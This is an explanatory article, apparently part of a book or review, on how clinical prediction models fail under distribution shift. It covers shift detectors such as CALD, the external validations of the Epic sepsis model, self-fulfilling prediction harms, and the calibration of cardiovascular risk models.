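Coverage can fall even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose a yes-or-no model is wrong about 20 of 100 patients, giving the true outcome a probability of 45% for ten of them and 10% for the other ten. If the prediction sets include every outcome with a probability of at least 45%, they miss the true outcome only for the second ten, so coverage is 90%. At a new hospital, the model is again wrong about 20 of 100 patients, but it gives the true outcome a probability of 10% for all 20. Accuracy is still 80%, but coverage has fallen to 80%.

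Coverage equals accuracy when every prediction set holds exactly one outcome, because that outcome is the model's most probable answer. In the kidney study, coverage was about 24% and almost every set held a single outcome, so accuracy had collapsed too. An accuracy benchmark would have detected that failure, but not the one in the constructed example.

### Calibrating on local patients

In the sepsis study, coverage returned to nearly 90% when the researchers set the threshold with labelled patients from the new group. They did this to show that the shift between hospitals was the main cause of the lost coverage. A hospital could set the threshold the same way with its own records, without retraining the model.

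The number of labelled patients needed to set the threshold depends on how precise the coverage has to be. With fewer than nine, a 90% target always produces sets containing every outcome. With 100, the standard deviation of the achieved coverage is about three percentage points, and with 1,000 it is about one. Setting a separate threshold for each outcome takes more data, because only patients who died can be used to set the threshold for "dies". In a unit where 10% of patients die, 100 deaths require about 1,000 patients.

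## Detecting a shift that harms the predictions

Calibrating on local patients requires their outcomes, which often arrive late or never. A hospital that predicts readmission within 30 days must wait 30 days to check a prediction, and it may never hear about patients who are readmitted elsewhere. A bank can wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. Until then, any check on the model can use only the new cases' features and the model's own predictions.

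### Harmful and harmless shifts

A shift can change the features a great deal without making the predictions worse. If the error rate within each group of patients stays the same,

rise in error = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × error rate in the group.

In a constructed example, a model is equally accurate for groups A and B but makes three times as many errors in group C:

| Group | Error rate | Old mix | Harmless shift | Harmful shift |
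|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| C | 30% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Overall error | | 14% | 14% | 22% |

Both shifts replace 40% of the patients with patients from another group, so a test that only checks whether the features have changed can't distinguish the two shifts. Larger samples also let such a test detect smaller differences, so a busy hospital would get an alarm for almost any change in its patients.

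*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 existing detection methods on seven harmless and seven harmful shifts. One method, maximum mean discrepancy (a standard measure of the distance between two feature distributions), raised an alarm for nearly every batch of cases in five of the seven harmless shifts.

The paper defines harm by accuracy. A shift is harmful if accuracy falls by more than about 4.8 points, a cut-off that comes from a formula for sampling error with 1,280 test cases:

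√(ln(1/0.05) / 1,280) ≈ 0.048.

The cut-off therefore depends on the number of test cases, not on how much a loss of accuracy matters in practice. With ten times as many cases, it would fall from 4.8 to 1.5 points, and four of the seven shifts classed as harmless would be classed as harmful if their accuracy gaps stayed the same. Applied to TableShift, the 4.8-point cut-off would class seven of the 15 tasks as harmless.

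### How CALD works

CALD, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, is a monitor for tabular foundation models, which also lose performance under shift. It builds on earlier detectors, such as Detectron and D3M, which retrain a conventional classifier to disagree with its own predictions. This is easier on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. CALD retrains only the output layers of the foundation model, as follows:

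1. Set aside 128 labelled cases from the training population as reference cases.
2. Take a batch of 128 other cases from the same population and save the model's predictions for them.
3. Retrain the output layers for 50 small steps with two goals, to predict the reference cases correctly and to contradict the saved predictions.
4. Record the loss on the reference cases, then restore the original model.
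5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are losses from 50 ID batches.
6. Do the same with a new, unlabelled batch. Raise an alarm if its reference loss is below the lowest 5% of the 50 earlier losses.

A low loss triggers the alarm because changing the model's answers for an unfamiliar batch need not affect its answers for the reference cases much. If the batch resembles the reference cases, the same change also spoils the model's answers for those cases, which keeps their loss high.

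The same idea can be written with gradients, which give the direction in which a loss rises fastest. Let a be the gradient of the reference loss, b the gradient of the loss for the second goal, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Then

change in reference loss per step ≈ −η × (‖a‖² + a·b).

Suppose η is 0.01 and ‖a‖² is 4. If the two goals conflict and a·b is −3, the reference loss falls by only 0.01 in a step. If they don't affect each other, a·b is 0 and the loss falls by 0.04.

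Nguyen and colleagues prove that this difference appears on average if

ε < γ/B,

where ε measures how much the model's internal representations of the new cases overlap with those of the reference cases, γ measures how strongly the two goals conflict on ID batches, and B is a constant. They estimated both sides on ten benchmarks and acknowledge that the condition failed on all ten. Their estimate of ε was never below 0.497, while the right-hand side never exceeded 0.0083 and was negative on eight benchmarks. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that CALD detects any of these shifts. When they measured the gradients directly, the conflict was stronger on ID batches in nine of the ten benchmarks, so the explanation may be right even where the theorem doesn't apply.

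### How often it raises a false alarm

The limit on false alarms doesn't depend on that condition. With K losses from ID batches and a target rate α,

probability of a false alarm ≤ α + 1/(K + 1).

The reasoning is the same as in conformal prediction, but with the losses of whole batches in place of the scores of single patients. With α = 5% and K = 50, the limit on the false-alarm rate is 7.0%. In tests without a shift, the rate averaged 6.4% to 6.8%, depending on the conditions. A hospital that tested one batch a week could expect up to three or four false alarms a year even if its patients never changed.

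The limit covers only batches from the same population, so CALD can raise an alarm for every harmless shift without exceeding the limit.

The user also has to fix every setting in advance, but for their main results Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each dataset, using data from the shifted population. Although a single fixed rate separated in-distribution from out-of-distribution batches about as well on average, results on individual datasets changed a lot. The AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.769 on one image dataset and rose from 0.675 to 0.999 on another.

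### Results on tables

With the foundation model TabICL, CALD raised an alarm for at least 99% of batches in six of the seven harmful shifts. With TabPFN, it reached that rate in only four, and in two others it caught just 19% and 46% of batches. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that CALD offers the best trade-off between catching harmful shifts and ignoring harmless ones. However, it raised false alarms for an average of 43% of harmless batches with TabICL and 53% with TabPFN.

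Only half of the 14 datasets are ordinary tables. The others are images and texts that separate networks convert into lists of numbers, and they include five of the seven harmful shifts. The table below shows the ordinary tables, with the share of batches for which CALD responded correctly in the last two columns. (Nguyen and colleagues define the gap as ID minus OOD accuracy, so the signs here are reversed.)

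| Dataset | Old → new population | Gap in accuracy (points) | Correct response | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | Men → women | +9.4 | No alarm | 100% | 100% |
| Diabetes readmission | Emergency → elective admissions | +2.3 | No alarm | 8% | 0% |
| Credit default | University → graduate school | −2.8 | No alarm | 0% | 76% |
| Folktables income | One US state → another | −3.1 | No alarm | 98% | 42% |
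| Bank marketing | Summer 2008 → autumn 2008 | −4.4 | No alarm | 2% | 0% |
| Heart disease | Cleveland → Hungary | −15.6 | Alarm | 71% | 71% |
| Forest type | 2,000–2,500 m → above 3,000 m | −83.5 | Alarm | 100% | 100% |

On these seven tables, CALD has no clear advantage over an older method, relative Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the new cases lie from the training cases in the model's internal representation. On average across the published rates, the older method responded correctly to 59% of harmless batches and 74% of harmful ones, while CALD responded correctly to 42% to 44% of harmless batches and 86% of harmful ones. Two harmful shifts are too few to rank the methods. Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare CALD with Detectron or D3M, because retraining a foundation model would take too much computation.

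The perfect result on adult income is also misleading. The reference loss separated men from women perfectly, but it rose for women instead of falling, and CALD raises an alarm only when the loss is low. CALD therefore missed a large change that happened to be harmless. The loss also rose instead of falling in two of the other three datasets on which Nguyen and colleagues report that CALD correctly raised no alarm for more than 90% of batches.

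A stronger signal doesn't reliably mean more harm, either. With TabPFN, the reference loss fell about five times as much on diabetes readmission as on a set of tissue images, even though accuracy rose on diabetes readmission and fell by 8.9 points on the images. In an artificial dataset, a small harmless change in the features didn't cause an alarm, but larger harmless changes did.

### Adding the model's confidence

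Nguyen and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by requiring a second signal, a drop in the model's confidence. They measured the drop as the average probability the model gives to the true outcome on labelled ID cases, minus the average probability of its top answer on the new batch. Their test used TabPFN and a fixed learning rate. The averages for confidence alone are calculated from their results for each dataset.

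| Alarm rule | No alarm on harmless shifts | Alarm on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD | 50% | 80% |
| Drop in confidence | 76% | 97% |
| Both | 83% | 77% |

The combined rule raises fewer alarms on harmless shifts than CALD alone, but confidence alone detects far more harmful shifts than either and needs no retraining. On the heart disease data, confidence alone raised an alarm for 98% of batches, compared with 29% for both CALD and the combined rule.

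A model's confidence helps detect a harmful shift only if it falls where the model is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an overconfident model could suppress true alarms. The kidney disease models that gave most MIMIC patients the same wrong answer might well have passed a check based on confidence.

Even one batch of outcomes can be more informative than any of these signals. With 128 labelled patients, the measured accuracy on the Hungarian heart data would have a standard error of about four points, so a drop of 15.6 points would be clear. CALD is therefore most useful before outcomes arrive.

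### Failures that an accuracy test leaves out

Nguyen and colleagues define harm by accuracy, so their results don't show whether CALD detects a loss of calibration. They list miscalibration without a shift as outside CALD's scope. But a shift can also cause miscalibration while accuracy stays the same or improves, as in the earlier constructed example where prevalence fell from 20% to 5%. That shift is harmless by the paper's definition, so an alarm would count as false.

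CALD might well have raised that alarm. When Nguyen and colleagues created strict label shifts in ten datasets, the reference loss separated the shifted batches with an AUROC of at least 0.92 in seven, even though the shifts barely changed accuracy. Some of the "false" alarms in the main results could likewise be useful warnings to someone who relies on the predicted risks.

Diabetes readmission may be such a case. TabPFN and a modified version of it have identical accuracies on this task, 88.6% for emergency admissions and 90.9% for elective ones, probably because both predict the same outcome for nearly every patient. If so, accuracy rose only because fewer elective patients were readmitted, and the rise is not evidence that the predicted risks are still right.

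Some calibration failures can't be detected without outcome data. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 20% risk for two equally large groups of patients. Then a change in treatment lowers the risk to 10% in one group and raises it to 30% in the other. The average risk is still 20%, and predicting "no" for everyone is still right 80% of the time. But a doctor who treats patients whose predicted risk is above 25% would now miss the whole second group. Since the features haven't changed, neither CALD nor any other monitor that uses only features and predictions could raise a justified alarm.

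The same limit applies to concept shifts that do lower accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues swapped the outcomes in ten datasets without changing the features, which lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 points. On nine of the ten, CALD separated the batches about as well as it did without a shift. This matters for tabular data because Liu and colleagues attributed most of the large drops in WhyShift to concept shift. Real concept shifts often come with changes in the features, which could still trigger an alarm, but the size of those changes may not match the loss of accuracy.

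### Adapting to drift instead of detecting it

Another response is to build a model that copes with the shift. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) does this by changing the synthetic data on which TabPFN trains. Ordinary TabPFN learns from tables generated by causal models, which are sets of equations in which some variables determine others. The same equations generate both the labelled examples and the cases to predict. Drift-Resilient TabPFN adds a second causal model that changes the equations over time, so the network trains to predict later data from earlier data.

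Helli and colleagues write that no earlier tabular method had consistently outperformed ordinary training that ignores shift. They present their model as an improvement that takes seconds on small and medium-sized datasets and needs no tuning.

Nguyen and colleagues found no such advantage on their own benchmark. The method's OOD accuracy was on average 1.4 points lower than standard TabPFN's, and 2.2 points lower on the harmful shifts, all of which remained harmful.

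However, the three largest losses, of 4.8 to 8.0 points, were all on images. On the seven ordinary tables, Drift-Resilient TabPFN was on average 0.3 points more accurate than standard TabPFN, because of a gain of 3.8 points on forest type. Only the bank marketing data involve a shift over time, and the two models were within 0.1 points of each other on them. That shift was abrupt, because the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two periods. The comparison is good evidence that the method doesn't protect against shifts in general, but it hardly tests the gradual drift that Helli and colleagues designed the method to handle.

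Nguyen and colleagues argue that users still need a detector because they can't know in advance whether their shift is the kind an adapted model is designed to handle. This is a reasonable case for using a detector alongside an adapted model, although CALD doesn't identify the kind of shift either.

### Finding unusual patients

An alarm from CALD applies to a whole batch and doesn't identify which patients have unreliable predictions. A doctor may instead want a warning about one patient who differs from those in the training data. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested whether a wide range of uncertainty estimates could provide this warning, using real medical records and groups of unusual patients that could plausibly matter in a clinic. Almost none of the methods gave convincing results, which partly contradicted earlier findings.

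This is harder than noticing a change in a batch, where small differences add up over many patients. It is also different from finding wrong predictions, as the Shifts weather data showed.

Cinà later worked with Zadorozhny, Thoral and Elbers on guidelines for evaluating such methods in medicine. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023) then introduced a benchmark for detecting out-of-distribution cases in tabular medical data.

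## The Epic sepsis alert in use

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive it if they get antibiotics and fluids early. In 2018, the US software company Epic Systems released a model that predicts sepsis from the records hospitals keep in its software. The Epic Sepsis Model is a logistic regression that gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Hundreds of US hospitals have used the model, and outside researchers have compared its performance in hospitals with Epic's figures.

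### The test at Michigan Medicine

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. A hospitalization counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if the patient had a relevant diagnosis code together with two signs of widespread inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. The alert threshold was 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

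The model had an AUROC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The published figures give these counts:

| Hospitalizations | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alert went off in 18% of hospitalizations but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis (its positive predictive value). Predicting "no sepsis" for every patient would have been more accurate (93.4% against 79.6%) but would have caught no cases.

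Of the 843 patients whose sepsis the model caught, 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Doctors had already treated the other 660 promptly.

### The number of alerts per case

Staff would have to check about 8 flagged patients to find one with sepsis (6,971/843), which is also the University of Michigan's own figure. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) gives the number as 15, but that is how many patients staff would have to check if they picked them at random (38,455/2,552).

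The burden is heavier if one counts only the cases that doctors had missed, since staff must evaluate about 38 flagged patients (6,971/183) to find one. Patient Safety Solutions gives a figure of 109 if staff recheck a patient at every alert and look only for sepsis that begins within four hours.

Whether 8 is too many depends on how much trouble a check is. Checking flagged patients is worthwhile for someone who would accept at least 7.3 unnecessary checks to find one case, meaning a decision threshold of 12.1% or less. Someone who would accept more than 17 would do better to check everyone, because about one in 18 unflagged patients had sepsis. The alert therefore has a higher net benefit than both checking everyone and checking no one only at thresholds between 5.4% and 12.1%.

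### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses, and that each hospital needs to tune the model before using it. It also said the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

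Epic is right that the threshold affects the number of false alarms, but the threshold can't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on it. With a higher threshold, the model would also catch fewer than the 33% of cases it caught at a threshold of 6, and catch them later. EHRIntelligence reported on an evaluation at thresholds of 8 to 10 in which doctors first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score crossed the threshold.

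Epic also cited patient outcomes: according to Healthcare Innovation, use of the system was associated with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths in a sample of 11,500 patients. Deaths are the right kind of outcome to measure, but the reduction could have had other causes, such as better care for all patients over the same period.

### Predictions before doctors suspect sepsis

Doctors often start treating sepsis before a patient formally meets the criteria for it. An alert that comes after treatment has started gives them little new information. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, therefore checked how well the model predicts sepsis before treatment starts. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at the same Michigan hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis.

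The researchers treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria. The researchers then assigned each hospitalization the highest score the model had given it up to a cut-off time, and compared three cut-off times. The last column is calculated from their positive predictive values.

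| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Flagged patients per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | About 6 |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | About 12 |
| Until the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | About 20 |

With the earliest cut-off, a flagged patient was hardly more likely to have sepsis than any other patient. Kamran and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't help find cases doctors haven't yet recognized.

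Part of the drop comes from predicting earlier, with less information. Sepsis patients' records held a median of 22 orders at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when the patients met the criteria. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that uses vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. The extra 0.06 perhaps reflects the Epic model's dependence on what doctors had ordered.

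Using each patient's highest score may also have lowered the last AUROC. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, while half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours. If scores counted until discharge for patients without sepsis, those patients had many more chances to get a high score.

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations had studied the same model with different workflows and had published findings that it helped patients. Both findings could be true, since an alert could speed up treatment that a doctor is already considering. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which sepsis patients did not get antibiotics any sooner with the model.

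### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted trees instead of logistic regression, and a hospital can fine-tune it on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still had the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures from Epic and tests the new version at four US health systems.

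The study covers 227,091 encounters, including emergency visits, between 2023 and 2025. It uses the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and a clear worsening of organ function. To make the sites comparable, the study sets each site's threshold so that the model catches 60% of cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
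| AUROC before doctors' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Flagged patients per case | About 8 | About 4 | 4 | 5 |
| High scores per score followed by sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

On the same patients, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%, so the new version is clearly better. The new version's performance also drops little when only predictions made before doctors' first order are counted. However, it still uses some information about what doctors do, since *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medication and procedures among the model's features.

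Hospitals can't simply copy each other's thresholds, because catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. The number of alerts can also change even when the model ranks patients equally well. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the first version ranked patients with Covid-19 about as well as those without it, but produced very different numbers of alerts for the two groups.

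The excluded cases in the last row are patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's scores that early, so the researchers left these patients out, which a hospital can't do. If these patients count as missed cases, the alert caught 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory instead of 60%.

Among the cases the alert caught, the median warning time before onset was between 1.9 and 10.3 hours, depending on the site. Even these warnings may be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before onset by the Sepsis-3 definition.

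### Why the first version did worse than Epic reported

Published AUROCs for the first version range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Such differences can have at least three causes.

One is a difference in patients. Epic developed the model on 405,000 encounters at three organizations, none of them Michigan Medicine. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. In the 2026 results, the first version's AUROC varied by 0.19 across four health systems that used the same definition of sepsis, which also suggests that the hospital matters.

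Epic defined the outcome, sepsis, using billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the 2021 study, objected that this trains a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognize, at the time they recognize it. Sepsis that everyone overlooks isn't labeled as sepsis in such data.

The model's inputs can also reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis, since the first version uses antibiotic orders. A hypothetical model might use only these orders to score 1,000 patients. Of these patients, 50 develop sepsis, and 40 of them already have an order when they meet the sepsis criteria. Of the other 950, 100 also have an order. The model's AUROC is about 0.85, although its scores only reflect what doctors already suspected. Before the first order, every patient has the same score, and the AUROC is 0.5.

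Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed to the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. But in Kamran and colleagues' study, moving the cut-off from discharge to onset lowered the AUROC by 0.25 at the same hospital and with the same definition of sepsis. That is more than the entire gap of 0.13 to 0.20, so a difference in patients may not be needed to explain it.

A benchmark with fixed labels could reveal the effect of different patients by testing a model at another hospital, but it couldn't reveal a poor outcome definition, because a model that predicts billing codes well will score well wherever billing codes are the labels. TableShift's sepsis task also has a single definition of onset, so a model's score can't show whether that definition places onset early enough to be useful.

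The model's dependence on doctors' orders is harder to classify. If doctors at the new hospital ordered tests differently, a benchmark would show a drop in performance, but the drop would look like any other concept shift. If doctors ordered tests the same way everywhere, performance wouldn't drop. A benchmark that records the time of each order could repeat Kamran and colleagues' analysis, but its designers would have to decide which predictions are still useful, as well as provide a label.

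### When the alert changes the labels

The hospitals in the 2026 study were using the new version while the researchers tested it, which makes the results harder to interpret. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, researchers infer a suspected infection from an order for a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert can prompt both:

1. A patient has failing organs for a reason other than infection, and the model gives a high score.
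2. The alert leads a doctor to order a culture and start antibiotics as a precaution.
3. The patient now meets the definition of sepsis.
4. The researchers count the alert as correct.

Suppose that 13 of 100 flagged patients would have met the sepsis definition without the alert. If the alerts lead clinicians to order cultures and antibiotics for five others with failing organs, those five now meet the definition too. The positive predictive value rises from 13% to 18%, although the model hasn't become any better at finding infections.

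Wong and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that this may have inflated accuracy. They consider a large effect unlikely because the share of patients with sepsis stayed the same when the new version replaced the old one. However, the old version had also triggered alerts before it was replaced, so the unchanged share can't show how alerts in general affect the labels. The comparison between the versions may also favour the new one, because only its scores triggered alerts during the study, while the old version ran silently.

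### A harmful model with a good AUROC

The alert in this example changes only who counts as having sepsis, but a model can also change what happens to patients. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can worsen doctors' treatment decisions and still rank patients at least as well as before. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and harmful if outcomes get worse for a group of patients.

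In one example, a hospital wants to spare some patients with terminal cancer the side effects of palliative radiotherapy, so it treats only those predicted to live for at least six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withholds treatment from the patients it would help most.

In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and their survival doesn't depend on radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours. The model predicts a 70% chance of survival for the first group and 50% for the second, which is right as long as everyone gets radiotherapy. The hospital then restricts radiotherapy to patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 60%.

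| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy (60% threshold) | 60% | 70% |

Twenty more people die within six months, and AUROC and accuracy rise by 10 points. The patients with the worse prognosis now do even worse, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

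A model that helps patients can lower its own AUROC. Suppose 100 patients have a 40% risk of a complication and another 100 have a 10% risk. A hospital that used to treat nobody starts giving a preventive drug to the group the model flags as high-risk, and that group's risk falls to 15%. This prevents 25 complications, but the AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC might switch it off.

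Worse calibration at least shows that something has changed. In the radiotherapy example, the model still predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, though only 30% of them now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated before its introduction stays calibrated afterwards only if its use changes no treatment that affects the outcome. But calibration also gets worse in the preventive drug example, so this doesn't show whether patients are better or worse off.

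Recalibration could even hide the harm. If the hospital lowered the prediction for fast-growing tumours to 30%, the model would be perfectly calibrated, and its predictions would seem to justify withholding treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar problem with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital denies ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, it may never notice that better machines could now save some of them.

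*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that even a prediction that changes no outcome can prevent doctors from learning. If doctors stop treating a patient because a model predicts death, the patient's death appears to confirm the prediction, whether or not treatment would have worked.

The theorem about calibration applies only when the treatment can change the predicted outcome. Surgery doesn't change whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, so a diagnostic model such as ADNEX can stay calibrated and still improve decisions.

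The proofs also assume a simple setting in which the model has one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Sepsis care doesn't fit these assumptions, because doctors already treat the patients they suspect of having it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a low AUROC after deployment, as in the 2021 Michigan study, could in principle be a sign of a beneficial model. That is unlikely in this case because, according to Kamran and colleagues, the 2021 study left out hospitalizations in which the model could have triggered an alert.

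### Why a fixed dataset can't contain this shift

A dataset records each patient's outcome only under the treatment that patient received. In the radiotherapy example, the old records show that 50 of 100 treated patients with fast-growing tumours survived, but they include no untreated patients with such tumours. If radiotherapy did nothing, 50 would also survive without it, and the new policy would be harmless. The records would be identical whether radiotherapy helped these patients or did nothing, so AUROC, calibration, coverage and any other measure calculated from them would be identical too.

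Net benefit doesn't solve the problem either, because it counts each true positive as a gain, which is right only if acting on one helps. Adding more hospitals to the benchmark could solve it only if some of them treated similar patients differently. Even then, researchers would have to assume that they had measured everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

A benchmark could include records from after a model was introduced, and these would reflect the model's effects. But they would also reflect the effects of new drugs, new staff and different patients, and there would be no way to separate the model's effects from the others.

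### What a trial or a staged rollout can show

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomized trial the best test. Researchers randomly choose which caregivers see the model's predictions, then compare average outcomes between the two groups' patients. Randomizing individual patients would be less reliable, since a nurse who learned something from one patient's alert may treat the next patient differently.

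A hospital that plans to introduce an alert everywhere can still study its effect by staging the rollout. If wards switch the alert on in random order, a few each month, researchers can compare wards with and without it in the same month. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the alert's effect from the effects of whatever else changed at that time.

A hospital could also run the sepsis model silently in wards that don't yet show its alerts. Researchers could then compare patients whose scores reached the alert threshold in those wards with similar-scoring patients in wards that do show alerts. They would need to measure outcomes such as deaths, because the alert can affect who is diagnosed with sepsis.

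Such tests are feasible. Tarabichi and colleagues ran a randomized test of a sepsis warning system in an emergency department, aiming to get antibiotics to patients sooner (cited in Wong and colleagues' 2026 paper). Showing an effect on deaths takes far more patients. If 10% of flagged patients normally die, a trial needs about 27,000 flagged patients, half with the alert and half without, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 9%. Randomizing whole wards instead of individual patients raises the number further. At the rate of alerts in the 2021 study, a single hospital would need more than three years to reach even 27,000.

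## Cardiovascular risk models in new populations: calibration and net benefit

Net benefit can't replace a trial of a model, but it is much cheaper to measure because it needs only existing records. In *Generalizability of cardiovascular disease clinical prediction models*, Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) measured it for 104 published models using patients from 17 clinical trials. Their 158 external validations also measured ranking and calibration, so they show how often models fail on all three.

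### Matching models to patients

The models come from a registry at Tufts Medical Center in Boston, which lists 1,382 cardiovascular models published between 1990 and 2015. Gulati and colleagues considered 674 of them, for patients with acute coronary syndrome (mainly heart attacks), patients with heart failure, and healthy people at risk of heart disease. They matched models to trials in three steps:

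1. Research staff looked for trials with roughly the same kind of patients and outcomes as the model.
2. Clinicians checked whether each pairing made medical sense.
3. The team kept a pairing only if the trial had recorded everything needed to calculate each patient's predicted risk.

Only 15% of the models passed. Most of the others failed because the trials hadn't recorded the features they needed. Clinicians then graded 57 model-trial pairings as "related", meaning that the model's original patients had no clinically relevant differences from the trial's, and 101 as "distantly related".

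This is a convenience sample of older models and older trials, and a few trials dominate it. Gulati, Brazil and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Prediction Models for Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease*, report that 67 of the 88 validations in healthy people used just two trials, one in women and the other in people with diabetes.

### The loss of AUROC

The median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in the trials. Gulati and colleagues also calculated how much each model's lead over random guessing (an AUROC of 0.5) shrank, and the median reduction was 49%.

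AUROC can fall in a new population even if every predicted risk is correct. Suppose half of a population has a 10% risk and the other half 30%. A model that predicts exactly these risks has an AUROC of 0.66. In a trial where half the patients have a 15% risk and the other half 25%, a model whose predictions are also exact has an AUROC of 0.58, because the patients' risks are closer together. Trials often have narrow entry criteria, which can lower AUROC in this way.

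Gulati and colleagues calculated a model-based AUROC, the value a model would have in the new patients if its predicted risks were correct. The drop from the original AUROC to the model-based one reflects the different mix of patients, and any further drop in the observed AUROC reflects errors in the model. The median model-based AUROC was 0.68.

Gulati and colleagues attribute about half of the loss to the mix of patients. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite the same medians but attribute only a third of the loss to patient mix. They seem to have swapped the two parts, since the drop due to patient mix, from 0.76 to 0.68, is two thirds of the total. All these shares are approximate because the medians cover different sets of pairings.

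### The loss of calibration

Gulati and colleagues could assess calibration in 132 validations. The median calibration slope was 0.64, so the predictions were usually too extreme. They also measured the average distance between predicted risks and observed frequencies, divided by the prevalence, and found a median of 0.53. At that value, if 10% of patients have the outcome, predictions are off by about five percentage points on average.

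Models tested on patients similar to their development populations had a higher AUROC than models tested on distantly related patients (0.67 against 0.62) and a better calibration slope (0.77 against 0.59), but their average error was almost the same (0.53 against 0.52). Testing on similar patients therefore did not guarantee accurate risk estimates.

### How to read a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the decision threshold. It has one line for the model, one for treating everyone and a flat line at zero for treating no one. The model is worth using at thresholds where its line is highest.

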